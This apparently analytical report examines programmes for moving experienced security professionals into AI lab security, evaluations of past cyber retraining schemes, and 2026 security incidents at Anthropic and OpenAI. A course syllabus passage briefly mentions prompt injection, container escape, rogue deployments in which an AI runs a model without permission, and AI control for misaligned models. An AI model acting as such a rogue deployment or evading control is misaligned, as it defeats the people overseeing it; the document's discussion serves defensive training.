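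According to the guide, the field is short of people in every area, especially infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Infrastructure security covers the networks, cloud systems and data centres that a lab runs on. Verification means checking what an AI developer is building or running, for example so that two countries can confirm that they are both keeping to an agreement. Hardware specialists might design chips that can prove their identity and location, or packaging that reveals tampering. Few people have both long security experience and a real understanding of modern AI.

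Infrastructure security is the only specialism clearly short of staff inside labs. Much of the demand for verification and hardware specialists comes from think tanks, governments and start-ups that want to make AI agreements enforceable. 80,000 Hours reports that even non-profits and small companies can match the pay of other security jobs, so a scheme could move experienced people into AI security without sending many of them to a lab.

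### A week in Singapore

The AI Security Bootcamp (AISB) changed its intake in line with this advice. Its first course, in London, taught security to people with machine-learning experience. For the second, in Singapore from 20 to 26 April 2026, the organisers wanted people with at least five years of hands-on security work and did not require a background in AI. They planned for 10 to 12 participants over seven days, compared with 20 over four weeks in London. At eight hours a day, the Singapore course would total 56 hours, less than half the London total, though participants had to learn the basics of machine learning before they arrived.

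A shorter course suits people with senior jobs. This one ran from a Monday to a Sunday, so someone with an ordinary job needed only five days of leave. AISB paid for the course and accommodation but offered travel support only in some cases. It promised decisions by 28 March, about three weeks before the start.

The organisers scheduled the bootcamp close to two large security conferences in the city. DEF CON Singapore, from 28 to 30 April, began two days after the bootcamp ended, so people could attend both on one trip. Black Hat Asia, from 21 to 24 April, fell in the middle of the bootcamp. Nobody could attend both in full, which makes the overlap more useful for finding guest speakers than participants.

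On the first day, participants would list the ways an attacker might target a particular AI system, which they would then attack and defend during the week. The next two days would cover attacks on models, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The fourth day would cover the infrastructure that runs models, including how a program can break out of the container meant to isolate it and how to keep customers apart when they share processors. Participants would then study RAND's work on protecting model weights and ways to detect rogue deployments, in which a person or an AI runs a model without permission. The last two days would cover data centres, staff vetting, hardware supply chains and AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

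A penetration tester would already know how to approach much of the fourth day, such as breaking out of a container, but would need to learn how AI processors change the problem and what an intruder could take. This existing knowledge is probably why the organisers thought a week could be enough. About half of the programme covered the specialisms that 80,000 Hours calls scarcest, with no more than a day or two on each. A network engineer would not become a hardware specialist in that time, but would leave with a better idea of which AI problems match their skills, which is useful when choosing a job.

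It is unclear how strictly AISB applied the experience requirement. Another version of AISB's call, with the same dates and deadline, has no five-year minimum and requires only a strong background in one of the course's subjects. In both versions, selection consists of a written application, a short work exercise and a 30-minute interview. AISB doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or attended, or whether any of them changed jobs.

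### Heron's part-time fellowship

Nitzan Shulman, who led the security side of the Singapore course, heads cyber security at the Heron AI Security Initiative, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Heron runs a four-month remote research fellowship for experienced security professionals. According to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, fellows work 8 to 30 hours a week in small teams with expert advisers, and can use shared offices in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco. They need a strong background in security or cryptography but no AI experience.

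Four months at those hours is 140 to 520 hours, so even the lightest version takes more than twice as long as the Singapore course. The fellowship pays $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage of a project. If a project had three stages, a fellow working the minimum hours would earn $21 to $43 an hour, compared with about $62 for the median American security analyst. At 30 hours a week, the rate would fall to $6 to $12. This looks like a token payment for people who keep their jobs, and few could live on it.

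Heron runs a fellowship with the research organisation Apart Research. Applicants choose three projects from a list, then provide a work sample, their years of experience in their main specialty, and a realistic estimate of their free hours each week. Those with no sample to share can still apply, which matters for people from intelligence agencies or corporate security teams, whose best work is often secret.

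For the same people, the fellowship's main benefit may be its output. Teams aim to produce a paper, a technical report or an open-source prototype, and the programme pays for travel to conferences. A defender who has spent ten years on confidential investigations would have work that a lab could read before an interview. A research paper is weaker evidence for an operational job, though. It can show that someone understands how attackers might steal weights through a side channel, but it gives little indication of how they would handle an overnight alarm.

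Heron also offers fellows mentorship and career connections, according to a second listing, *AI Security Fellowship*, which gives a deadline of 3 January 2026, a week later than the first. Heron doesn't seem to have published the number of fellows, the papers they produced or the jobs they went on to. The application form has no question about whether applicants want to work at a lab, so counting only lab placements could understate what the programme achieves.

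### Meeting people at security conferences

The AI Security Forum reaches far more people than either programme but spends much less time with each. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), by co-organiser FAR.AI, reports that around 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers gathered in Paris on 9 February 2025. According to the Forum's schedule, another event for about 200 people followed in Las Vegas on 7 August, and a third of the same size was planned for Tel Aviv on 10 December. The Forum and Heron were among the Tel Aviv organisers.

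The Las Vegas forum took place alongside DEF CON, one of the world's best-known hacker conferences, so thousands of people with the right skills were already in town. Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team was due to describe how the company had reached its ASL-3 standard, and his colleague Wim van der Schoot was to run an exercise in which participants made decisions for labs, governments and state attackers. The talks ended at 7.15 pm, and the programme included almost four hours for dinner and networking.

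At such an event, a hacker who has never considered working for an AI lab could hear what the work involves and talk over dinner with the person in charge of that work, which is hard to get from a job advert. The labs' security leaders also meet people they might want to hire. The AI Security Forum lists Clinton and a former head of security at Google DeepMind among its advisers.

Recruitment is only one of the events' purposes. Many of the speakers in Las Vegas already worked on AI security, and their subjects included AI tools for attackers, government competitions and the verification of international agreements. According to the AI Security Forum, the speakers in Tel Aviv included two investors and a grant-maker's employee. Some attendees may therefore have been more interested in starting a company than in joining one.

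The Washington forum is smaller and focuses more on policy, but its audience may be the most suitable for a lab worried about attacks by states. About 150 people attended in 2025, and the AI Security Forum arranged another invitation-only event for 18 June 2026. It lists the NSA, the US Department of Defense and the American cyber-defence agency CISA among past participants' employers. Many local specialists in state-level attackers can't easily discuss their work in public, so a private event is a sensible way to meet them.

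Attendance is a poor measure of whether these events bring security professionals into AI. The four events in 2025 had about 750 places in total, but some people probably went to more than one, and many already had jobs in the field. FAR.AI's account of the Paris event summarises the talks but doesn't report any introductions or hires. The organisers could learn a lot by asking the security professionals who came whether they had since applied to a lab, and whether they had planned to before the event.

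### Anthropic's security fellows

Anthropic runs the only one of these programmes with published job figures. Its AI Security Fellows spend four months researching how AI can protect code and infrastructure, but the programme isn't a scheme for recruiting the company's own security staff. Anthropic accepts promising technical people whatever their previous experience, provided they are fluent in Python and have a strong background in a technical subject such as mathematics, physics or security. Experience of penetration testing or finding software flaws helps but isn't necessary.

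The programme is full-time and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, about $67,000 over the four months. Anthropic also provides roughly $15,000 a month for computing, so each fellow costs about $127,000, not counting mentors' time. Over a full year the stipend would be about $200,000, close to what the best-paid tenth of American security analysts earn. A senior specialist might still take a large pay cut to join, and would usually have to leave a job with no guarantee of another.

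More than 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, and more than 40 percent received a full-time job offer. These figures cover the whole programme, including AI safety research, and Anthropic doesn't give separate ones for security. It also doesn't say how many fellows accepted their offers or how many joined its security team. Anthropic chose the fellows after technical tests and interviews, so some of those who got offers could probably have got them by applying directly.

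Fellows mostly use outside systems, such as openly available models, instead of Anthropic's own. This lets the company work with people it hasn't fully vetted, but means they don't practise defending the clusters that store its model weights. The most direct benefit to lab security may come from their research. If a fellow builds a tool that finds flaws in access controls, Anthropic's security team can use it whether or not the fellow joins the company.

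### Paying for a change of career

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offers *Career development and transition funding*, which pays individuals while they study, explore career options or look for work. People in any country and at any career stage can apply if they want to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The grants can cover a degree, a professional certificate, an unpaid internship or a few months of independent study. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within about six weeks. In May 2026 it began reviewing applications with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that offers similar grants, but it still makes the final decision.

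Coefficient Giving's programme could help an experienced security professional who wants three months to learn about AI and meet possible employers, but it seems aimed at other people. None of the nine example applicants that Coefficient Giving describes is an experienced security professional moving into AI. The only one connected with security is a software engineer who wants to retrain in the field by studying for certificates. The four past recipients it features came from software engineering, computational biology, chemical engineering and law.

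Security professionals may also have trouble meeting one of Coefficient Giving's conditions. It wants to fund people for whom the money makes a difference, usually because they can't get enough elsewhere. A specialist who earns $250,000 a year and has good savings might not qualify, even if a grant would persuade them to move sooner. A quick job offer would probably help such a person more than a grant.

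The programme provides one of the few estimates of what a participant would have done without help. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, received a grant to move into AI safety and ended up with a full-time job testing what AI can do in biology. Cai thinks the move would have taken several months longer without the money. This is a single favourable case from outside security, chosen by the funder, but the estimate is plausible because Cai credits the grant only with speeding up the move.

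Coefficient Giving can also support security recruitment indirectly by offering money for training and mentorship programmes in several fields related to AI, including information security.

### From first contact to a signed contract

Experienced security professionals can drop out at many points before starting work at an AI lab. The table shows the main points and the programmes that might help at each.

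| Step | What can stop the candidate | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing about the work | Has never thought of an AI lab as an employer | Forum events, career guides |
| Feeling qualified | Assumes the job needs years of machine learning | 80,000 Hours' advice, the Singapore course |
| Having time to explore | Can't leave a well-paid job for months | Heron's part-time hours; grants for some people |
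| Having work to show | Past work is secret or has nothing to do with AI | Heron's projects, Anthropic's fellowship |
| Finding the right vacancy | Doesn't know which team needs their skills | Individual advice, introductions at events |
| Passing tests and interviews | Is out of practice, or lacks a skill the team needs | Course exercises, a little |
| Passing vetting | The lab can't confirm a work history or rule out foreign pressure | Nothing here; the lab must do this |
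| Accepting the offer | Pay, location, visa or distrust of the company | Mostly up to the lab |

Most programmes help people early in the hiring process, but many of the obstacles specific to labs come later. Suppose that out of 100 experienced people who are interested, 50 apply, ten get offers and five accept. A programme that persuaded the other 50 to apply could produce five more hires if they were just as good. Without any programme, the lab could gain three more hires by making its offers attractive enough that eight out of ten people accepted. Doing both would bring the total from five to 16. This invented example shows why a good bootcamp can have little effect on a lab that loses people at the last step.

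Location is a problem for the Singapore course. 80,000 Hours notes that much of the most important work is in the United States, with Britain second. An engineer who lives in Singapore may need to get a visa and move abroad before the course leads to a lab job. Anthropic sponsors visas for many full-time staff but not for its fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Some graduates might do more by protecting AI systems in Asia, though that wouldn't fill posts in San Francisco.

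Participants may also pass through several schemes, so the same hire could be counted more than once. 80,000 Hours describes AI security as a small, closely connected field, and its guide thanks both Shulman and a Coefficient Giving employee for their help. Someone could meet a recruiter at the Tel Aviv forum, attend the Singapore course, complete a Heron project and then join Anthropic, and all three organisers could report a placement.

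### Could they have applied unaided?

Experienced security professionals are good at finding jobs. They have contacts, recruiters pursue them, and labs advertise vacancies online. 80,000 Hours tells them to start applying immediately and says employers may hire them sooner than they expect. On this view, a course or fellowship mostly helps people who would have moved into AI anyway, and may even delay them.

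The way the schemes choose participants makes this worry more serious. AISB gave priority to people interested in the risks of advanced AI, and Heron looks for people willing to give up at least a day a week for four months. Such people are more likely than other defenders to have applied to a lab anyway, in which case they gain little from even a good course.

Some capable people do need encouragement to apply, however. DasSarma described candidates who wrongly thought themselves unsuited to Anthropic. A security engineer who believes that every job at a lab requires a doctorate in machine learning won't look at the adverts. An hour's conversation might be enough to correct that belief. A week's course would be excessive unless it also taught the engineer something that made them more useful.

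Motivation may be harder to change than a mistaken belief. Zabel and Muehlhauser reported difficulty hiring security professionals who weren't already motivated to reduce catastrophic risks in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019). If this is still true of AI work, the people worth reaching are those who don't yet care much about it. A forum next to DEF CON is more likely to reach them than a bootcamp that selects for existing interest.

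Advice also has some value if it only speeds up a move. If a specialist joins a lab four months early, the lab gains four months of work, even though the specialist would have come eventually. A few months could matter, since Anthropic thinks models could automate top-tier research as soon as early 2027. This benefit is smaller than that of recruiting someone who would not otherwise have joined, and a programme that claims it should report the number of months gained rather than count each case as a career change.

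### Taking defenders from other employers

Each specialist who moves to a lab leaves a gap at their previous employer. A bank that loses one of forty security engineers can probably manage. If the NSA loses someone who tracks the groups that attack AI labs, the labs might get worse warnings. The Washington forum puts labs in contact with people who do this tracking, so it is the most promising event but also the one most open to this objection.

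80,000 Hours gives one reason to think the moves are still worthwhile. Many people already work on modest harms from current models, while far fewer security professionals work on the worst outcomes that more advanced AI could cause. If that is right, an additional security professional will usually do more good in AI security than in a field where others could do the same work. This argument is stronger for someone leaving online retail than for someone leaving national defence.

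Recruiters can also look for people whose departure would do little harm elsewhere. Large companies have been laying off security staff, and hiring someone who is between jobs leaves no post empty. Part-time work also limits the harm, because a Heron fellow who keeps a job at a hospital still protects the hospital during the day. Tiredness may make the fellow less effective there, especially if the fellow works anywhere near 30 extra hours a week.

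### Sharing specialists between labs

Some specialists could work for an outside organisation that serves several labs. This is most attractive for rare skills that each lab needs only occasionally. Suppose five labs each need an expert for eight weeks a year to test whether a chip's power consumption leaks information. If each lab hired its own, all five experts would spend most of the year on other work. One person at a shared provider could do all 40 weeks of testing.

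Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, is one such company. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was due to speak in Las Vegas about securing weights from outside the labs. The schedule described the company as aiming to "radically improve the security posture of AI companies". 80,000 Hours lists Irregular among organisations working on verification and governance, a category that includes testing the cyber risks of new models. It cites SL5, a group named after RAND's highest security level, as one that works directly with leading AI companies to improve their defences.

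A written standard can spread scarce expertise further than a consultant can. If three hardware specialists agree on how to build a data centre that can resist attacks by a leading state, every lab's engineers can use their design, and each lab needs fewer people who could create one themselves. The engineers must still adapt the design to their own buildings and suppliers, and know when a cheaper component would make it insecure.

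Outside providers might recruit some people whom labs can't. A specialist who distrusts a particular AI company, or doesn't want to depend on its share price, may be happy to test its defences while working for someone else. But providers and labs compete for the same small group of experts, so anyone who joins a provider is unavailable to a lab. Using a provider saves labour only if it keeps its people busy on work several labs need.

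Sharing a security provider between labs also creates risks. Rival labs may not want the same person to learn all their weaknesses, and a state that broke into the provider could learn them too. Confidentiality rules and separate teams would reduce the danger but use up some of the labour that sharing was meant to save. To test the protection of model weights properly, an outsider may also need privileges that a lab gives to very few of its own employees.

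Sharing security staff between labs works best for design reviews, hardware tests and simulated attacks, which a lab can schedule. It works less well for detection staff, who have to be available at any hour and know what a lab's normal traffic looks like, and for insider-risk staff, who need to know the people they work with. Incident responders are also hard to share, because five labs could need the same one on the same night if one attacker targeted them all.

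## What evaluations of similar training schemes found

Governments have paid to retrain people for security jobs for about ten years, and a few have hired outside evaluators to assess the outcomes. These evaluations are the closest available evidence of how well the AI security courses might work, because the courses' organisers have published almost no results. But most of the government schemes prepared beginners for entry-level work, and labs mostly say they lack experienced people.

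| Scheme | Selection | Length | Finished | Known jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Retraining Academy, UK, 2017 | 55 from a national search | Ten weeks, full-time | Unknown | Two offers before the end |
| Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy, US, 2019, first group | 30 from over 1,500 | 13 weeks | 30 | No count |
| The same, second group | 20 from 600 | Eight weeks | 19 | About four |
| Cyber Skills Immediate Impact Fund, UK, to May 2019 | Seven projects with different rules, 478 people | Up to six months | 262 | 44 |
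| Upskill in Cyber, UK, 2022 | 217 from 1,876 | Ten weeks, online | 149 passed both exams | 39 |
| CyberCorps, US, since 2001 | Universities choose scholars, 6,146 so far | Up to three years | 5,341 | 95.3 percent placed |

Only the evaluators of the Impact Fund and Upskill in Cyber seem to have surveyed rejected applicants, and few of those replied.

### From a course to a job

Upskill in Cyber has the most thorough evaluation. The British government hired SANS to teach two courses online, and SANS chose students mainly by a two-hour test of aptitude and skill. According to Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics' *Upskill in Cyber Pilot Evaluation* (2023), 39 of the 217 students (18 percent) had found security jobs by 14 November 2022, about two months after the course was due to end. The final rate was probably higher, because another 58 students had secured interviews and 40 had yet to pass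 the second exam. If all 58 had got jobs, the rate would have reached 45 percent.

Students with established careers were reluctant to take a pay cut to start again at entry level, and a few planned further training in the hope of avoiding entry-level jobs. None of the five employers the evaluators interviewed had hired a student, although all five had helped with the programme.

In the American government, the same problem came from the pay system. The Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy trained civil servants from other fields as cyber defence analysts, who watch networks for signs of attack. Nextgov's *Cyber reskilling grads grow skills* (2019) reported that officials chose the first 30 from more than 1,500 applicants and that the graduates earned two professional certificates. (GovCIO Media's *First Cybersecurity Reskilling Cohort Graduates* puts the group at 25.) Mary Gabriel, who handled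 purchasing for the Coast Guard, wanted a security job afterwards but found that her civil-service grade was too high for an analyst post, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Reskilling Grads Gained Valuable Skills But Not New Jobs Yet* (2019). Another graduate was content to stay in her privacy job. The budget office that oversaw the academy said it was too early to count how many of the 30 had changed jobs.

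Officials considered lending Cyber Reskilling Academy graduates to security teams, or letting the training offset a lack of experience when they applied for jobs, Federal News Network reported. The academy's second cohort could include people who already worked in IT, according to the Federal CIO Council. Even so, only about 20 percent of that cohort's 19 graduates had got security jobs when the training contractor gave the figure in FedScoop's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy’s second cohort moves on, trainers reflect*.

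This is a poor result for a scheme that accepted 2 or 3 percent of its applicants and whose sponsor was also the employer. The government had a serious shortage of security staff and newly trained people on its own payroll, but no easy way to move them into security jobs. A lab has no civil-service grades and can pay a retrained engineer whatever it likes, but it still has to decide whether someone with ten years in software and ten weeks in security is a senior or junior hire. A lab that pays for a course should settle this, and name the posts that graduates can apply for, before the teaching starts.

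Britain's earlier Cyber Retraining Academy seems to have done better, though the evidence is mostly publicity. Professional Security reported that a former bartender and a military intelligence operator had job offers before the ten weeks were over. Computing's *Government Cyber Retraining Academy sees its first graduates get IT jobs* named Amazon and JP Morgan among the companies interviewing or hiring students. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *All You Need to Know about the Cyber Retraining Academy*, all 32 students of a first academy in 2015 went straight into jobs in the industry. The government doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of either academy, so outsiders can't check which jobs these were or how long people kept them.

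### Scholarships with a job attached

CyberCorps has by far the highest placement rate. It pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years, and graduates must then do security work for a government body, or teach the subject at a participating college, for as long as they held the scholarship. The *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), from the US National Science Foundation, which funds the scheme, puts the rate at 95.3 percent. Among graduates who started their first qualifying job between 2015 and October 2025, more than 80 percent did so within six months of graduating.

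Much of this is due to the terms of the scholarship. Graduates who don't serve have to repay the money. Federal agencies can hire scholars without the usual competition. The scheme also runs a job fair only for scholars, which 946 students and 72 agencies attended in January 2025.

Later that year the arrangement broke down when agencies cut staff and froze hiring. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reported that this had left many scholars in debt. CyberScoop reported that some agencies withdrew job offers, and that graduates who couldn't find a government job within 18 months faced having grants of $100,000 or more turned into loans. By November the government's personnel office planned to extend the deadline for many of them, according to Nextgov's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). There is no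 sign that the teaching had got worse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has urged the government to make hiring more certain for scholars and to work harder at keeping them.

The 95.3 percent figure covers all graduates since 2001, so one bad year would lower it only slightly. If another 300 people graduated and none found a post, the overall rate would fall only about five percentage points, to 90 percent.

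Seventy-two percent of supervisors rated the graduates above other staff in similar jobs. But universities had picked these students competitively, and more than half of recent graduates had master's degrees, so they might have outperformed their colleagues without the scheme. About 14 percent of those who had just completed their service said their employer had sent them on remedial training. That is respectable for beginners, who were still years short of the 10,000 hours that Assante and Tobey thought a capable professional needs.

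The most relevant figure for labs may be the 846 graduates who went to the NSA, more than to any other employer. Some will have learned there how state-level attackers work, but anyone starting such a scholarship today would need until well into the 2030s to gain that experience. A lab could quickly copy the bargain itself by offering people a conditional job before they train.

### Passing a test and doing the work

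Organisers can report what people learned much more easily than where they went afterwards. ISC2 promised free entry-level training and exams to a million people. Fore and Suarez (2023) reported in *A record high 4 million cybersecurity professionals are needed worldwide* that, after a year, 345,000 had enrolled and 36,000 had earned the certificate. That is about 10 percent of those who enrolled, though some of the others were presumably still studying, and signing up was free.

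Upskill in Cyber had a much higher pass rate, with 69 percent of its students having passed both exams by the same November count. But that rate leaves out the applicants SANS rejected, who were most of the total. The 149 students who passed were 8 percent of all 1,876 applicants. Many of the rejected applicants might have passed too, so the 8 percent figure doesn't show that the two schemes taught equally well. Neither scheme's pass rate measures how many people got security jobs.

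*Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners*, by Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, is the study closest in subject to the AI courses. They ran 12 evening workshops for people who work with AI between May and October 2024, then condensed the material into six in January and February 2025. Each workshop had an hour of lecture or discussion and an hour of practical work, such as attacking an image classifier or checking a dataset for bias. The paper reports 78 participants in total, but its enrolment figures for the two series, 26 and 30, add up to 56. Only five people finished the first series and 11 the second.

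On questions about AI security, the average score in the second series rose from 20 to 56 percent, but 19 people took the first test and only five took the last. Nazari and colleagues don't give the starting scores of those five, so the true gain could be large or small. If the five had averaged 50 percent at the start and the other 14 about 9 percent, the overall average would still have been 20 percent, and most of the apparent gain would have come from weaker students leaving. On the last test, the five got between three and 14 of the 15 questions right.

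They also concluded that the shorter series taught about as much and kept more people. Its completion rate was higher (37 percent, against 19 percent), but it required 12 hours instead of 24 and enrolled a different mix of people, which weakens the comparison. The comparison of learning is weaker still, because only two people from the longer series filled in the final survey. The dropout figures are more useful for a part-time scheme such as Heron's fellowship. At the Reskilling Academy, where civil servants trained with their employer's support, 19 of 20 finished.

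Even a real gain on a test would not show that someone can do the job. Tests mostly cover what the course has just taught, in questions with known answers. A security engineer at a lab has to notice which of several hundred unusual events matters, and then persuade a researcher to stop an experiment. The Reskilling Academy's tests were unusually realistic, since students had to trace an intrusion through a simulated network. Of the 19 graduates, 16 finished in a higher skill band than they started in, but only about four got security posts. The workshop paper cites an eight-month study that found no link between employees' recent security training and their ability to avoid fraudulent emails.

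People's ratings of their own knowledge are less reliable than tests. Among Upskill in Cyber students who answered surveys both before the programme and ten weeks later, the share who called their knowledge of security advanced rose from 12 to 73 percent. They had learned a lot from a foundation course and one called Security Essentials, but few employers would call their knowledge advanced.

Surveys of former participants have a related weakness, because people with good news are more likely to reply. MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train people for AI safety research, both ask alumni what they went on to do, and a security scheme could easily copy them. If 50 out of 100 alumni answer and 40 of them work in the field, the reported rate is 80 percent, but if none of the other 50 do, the true rate is 40 percent. Asking alumni how much the course helped adds another problem, because they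 can't know what they would have done without it. Upskill students with new jobs rated the course's role in getting those jobs 8.5 out of 10, but only eight people answered.

### Counting extra hires

What a funder needs to know is how many people work in AI security because of a course. A simple formula gives the answer:

*extra hires = participants × share hired × share of those hires that would not have happened anyway*

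A hypothetical bootcamp has 12 participants. A quarter of them get security jobs at labs, and half of those hires would not have happened without the course, so the bootcamp produces 12 × 25 percent × 50 percent = 1.5 extra hires. The organisers can count the participants and the hires, but they have to estimate how many of the hires would have happened anyway.

The cost of each extra hire depends heavily on this estimate. The London bootcamp's grant came to about $11,200 a place. At that rate, 12 places cost roughly $134,000, or $90,000 for each extra hire. If only 10 percent of the hires depended on the course, each extra hire would cost about $450,000, and a funder might do better to spend the money on something else.

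A course that selects stronger applicants can raise its placement rate without producing more extra hires. Suppose the same course becomes well known and picks the 12 best people from a much better field. Nine of them join labs, so the placement rate triples to 75 percent. But on average 7.5 of the nine would have been hired anyway, so the course still produces 1.5 extra hires. A rival with a rate of 25 percent looks much worse, though both have done the same amount of good. QA (2021), a British training company, offered 200 places on a government pilot with no entry requirements. Nobody should expect its placement rate to match that of a scheme with a stiff entrance test, however good the teaching was. The same caution applies to the job offers that Anthropic's fellows received.

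The placement rate also depends on which participants the organisers count. *Evaluation of the Cyber Skills Immediate Impact Fund Pilot* (2020), which the consultancy RSM produced for Britain's culture and digital department (DCMS), covers seven small projects that together had placed 44 people. That is 9 percent of the 478 who took part, or 17 percent of the 262 who finished. One project taught 187 young people who weren't expected to start work soon. Without them, the rate among those who finished is 59 percent (44 of 75).

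RSM then estimated that 60 to 75 percent of the results depended on the fund, which gives 26 to 33 extra jobs out of the 44 counted. Some of those 44 were internships or work placements. This is the only official attempt at the full calculation among these schemes, and RSM warned against relying on the figures because only 54 participants and 20 rejected applicants had answered its surveys.

The share would probably be lower for experienced professionals, who can find and apply for lab jobs without help. Many of the Impact Fund's participants were autistic people or lone parents who had trouble getting through ordinary recruitment. But the formula counts all hires equally, and one extra hire with 15 years' experience could be worth more to a lab than a dozen beginners.

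It also measures only the effect on the participant. If a lab hires someone from the course instead of an equally good applicant, the participant gets a job but the lab is no better off. If two-thirds of those 1.5 extra hires took posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, the gain to lab security is half a person, plus whatever the displaced applicants do elsewhere.

### Following the people who just missed a place

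Evaluators can estimate a course's effect on employment by comparing participants with applicants who nearly got in. Organisers score every applicant, admit those above a cutoff, and a year later ask people on both sides of it what jobs they have. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, so a jump in job rates at that point is likely to come from the course. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

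Comparing all participants with all rejected applicants would be misleading, because Upskill students scored an average of 66 in the entrance test, against 39 for rejected applicants, and were more likely to have a job already. The evaluators thought that comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff would work for a second round of the programme. However, they planned to measure knowledge, interest and confidence, not whether people had found security jobs.

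The evaluators' main difficulty was getting replies. Of 1,659 people whom SANS had not accepted, 93 answered the survey, and some others complained that they didn't see why they were being contacted. In the next round, the evaluators expected replies from about 14 rejected applicants within 12 points of the cutoff, but they needed 108 to detect even a medium-sized effect. Combining two rounds would have lowered the number needed to 48, but they expected 21 replies.

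An AI security course has a dozen participants, not 200. In the invented bootcamp, 25 percent of participants get lab jobs, and 12.5 percent would have done so without it. If the organisers of a course with the same effect follow 12 participants and 12 applicants who narrowly missed a place, there is roughly a 30 percent chance that at least as many of the rejected applicants will get lab jobs, even though the course has doubled people's chances. To be reasonably sure of detecting a difference of that size, they would need about 150 people in each group. That would take 13 rounds of the course, by which time both the course and the job market would have changed.

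Several organisers could pool their results, but they would first have to ask applicants the same questions and score them similarly. AISB selects partly by interview, so it would need to write down a ranking before making offers. The method measures the effect only for borderline candidates. The strongest may gain less because they could have managed alone, or more because they are close to being employable. Rejected applicants may take another course, which would make the original course look less useful than it was.

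Where demand is high, applicants on a waiting list make a better comparison group. SANS turned away roughly 330 Upskill applicants because the course was full, and some of them may have been as able as those it accepted but slower to apply. An oversubscribed course could create such a group deliberately by drawing lots between applicants it rates equally.

### Asking employers whom they would have hired

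The other method is to examine the few hires a small course produces. When a lab hires a participant, the organisers ask the hiring manager who the next choice was. The lab gained little if a second candidate was of similar quality, but a lot if the post had been open for nine months and the manager would have kept looking. The manager may also be able to say whether the participant's work on the course affected the decision. It is best to ask within a few weeks, before the people involved come to see the hire as inevitable.

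This addresses displacement, which the comparison of applicants misses. A near-miss study would count a job as a benefit of the course even if the lab had turned down an equally good candidate to hire the participant.

But a manager doesn't know whether the participant would have applied without the course. An engineer who first heard about lab security at a bootcamp looks the same in an interview as one who had planned the move for years. To find out, the organisers would need to ask participants, ideally on the course application form, which jobs they have applied for in the past six months and which they intend to apply for in the next six. Applicants who want a place may exaggerate or play down their job search, and it isn't obvious which.

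A course with 12 participants might lead to three hires, all of whom could have the same manager. One overly generous or harsh answer would change the result by a third. Labs may also refuse to discuss rejected candidates or gaps in their security teams. A manager who sits on the course's advisory board, or hopes to recruit from it again, has a reason to answer favourably. Still, a funder would learn more from three careful answers than from a placement rate. No organiser of an AI security course appears to have published any such answers.

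## What security incidents and AI capability tests say about the skills needed

Two incidents in October 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, show which security skills the labs needed, but neither is good evidence that a team was too small. Break-ins are more visible than hiring. Labs don't publish how long their security posts stay open, and course organisers rarely publish their placements.

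### A break-in through bought software

Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI-based security tools. In early October it told Anthropic that its own AI agents had found a way into some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other firms for sales and administration. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Cathedral shared its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

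Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and reached contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said, according to Inc. Russia, that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying the suppliers' products. The 12-hour figure does not include those failed attempts.

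The companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral argued that every American company should worry if ordinary business software can expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk to national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both had commercial interests in the dispute, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but said the whole industry struggles with outside software connected to company systems.

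The skill needed was managing supplier risk, which means knowing what each bought product can access, limiting that access, and noticing unusual activity that comes through the product. Much of this work is fairly routine, and the ordinary job market supplies people who do it. A lab that hired only specialists in defending against state-level attackers could still have its salary records stolen through a supplier's product.

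A break-in is weak evidence about the size of a lab's security team, because good teams have break-ins too. Suppose a lab uses 200 outside products, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an intruder in. The chance of at least one break-in that year is 63 percent. If a larger team halved the risk from every product, the chance would still be 39 percent. If the larger and smaller teams seemed equally likely beforehand, a break-in would raise the probability of the smaller team from 50 percent to about 62 percent.

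Several incidents of the same kind would be more informative than one. Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders had used information from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company, to help gain access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. Two supplier problems at one lab suggest a weakness in how it handles suppliers, but the cause could be haste or lax rules, which extra staff wouldn't necessarily fix.

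### A recorder in a conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in one of its conference rooms. Nine days later, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

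According to the criminal complaint, as described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, office cameras showed the engineer, who had no authority to enter the room, near it about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The company said it used its own models to work out where the recorder came from. It dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that they had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for.

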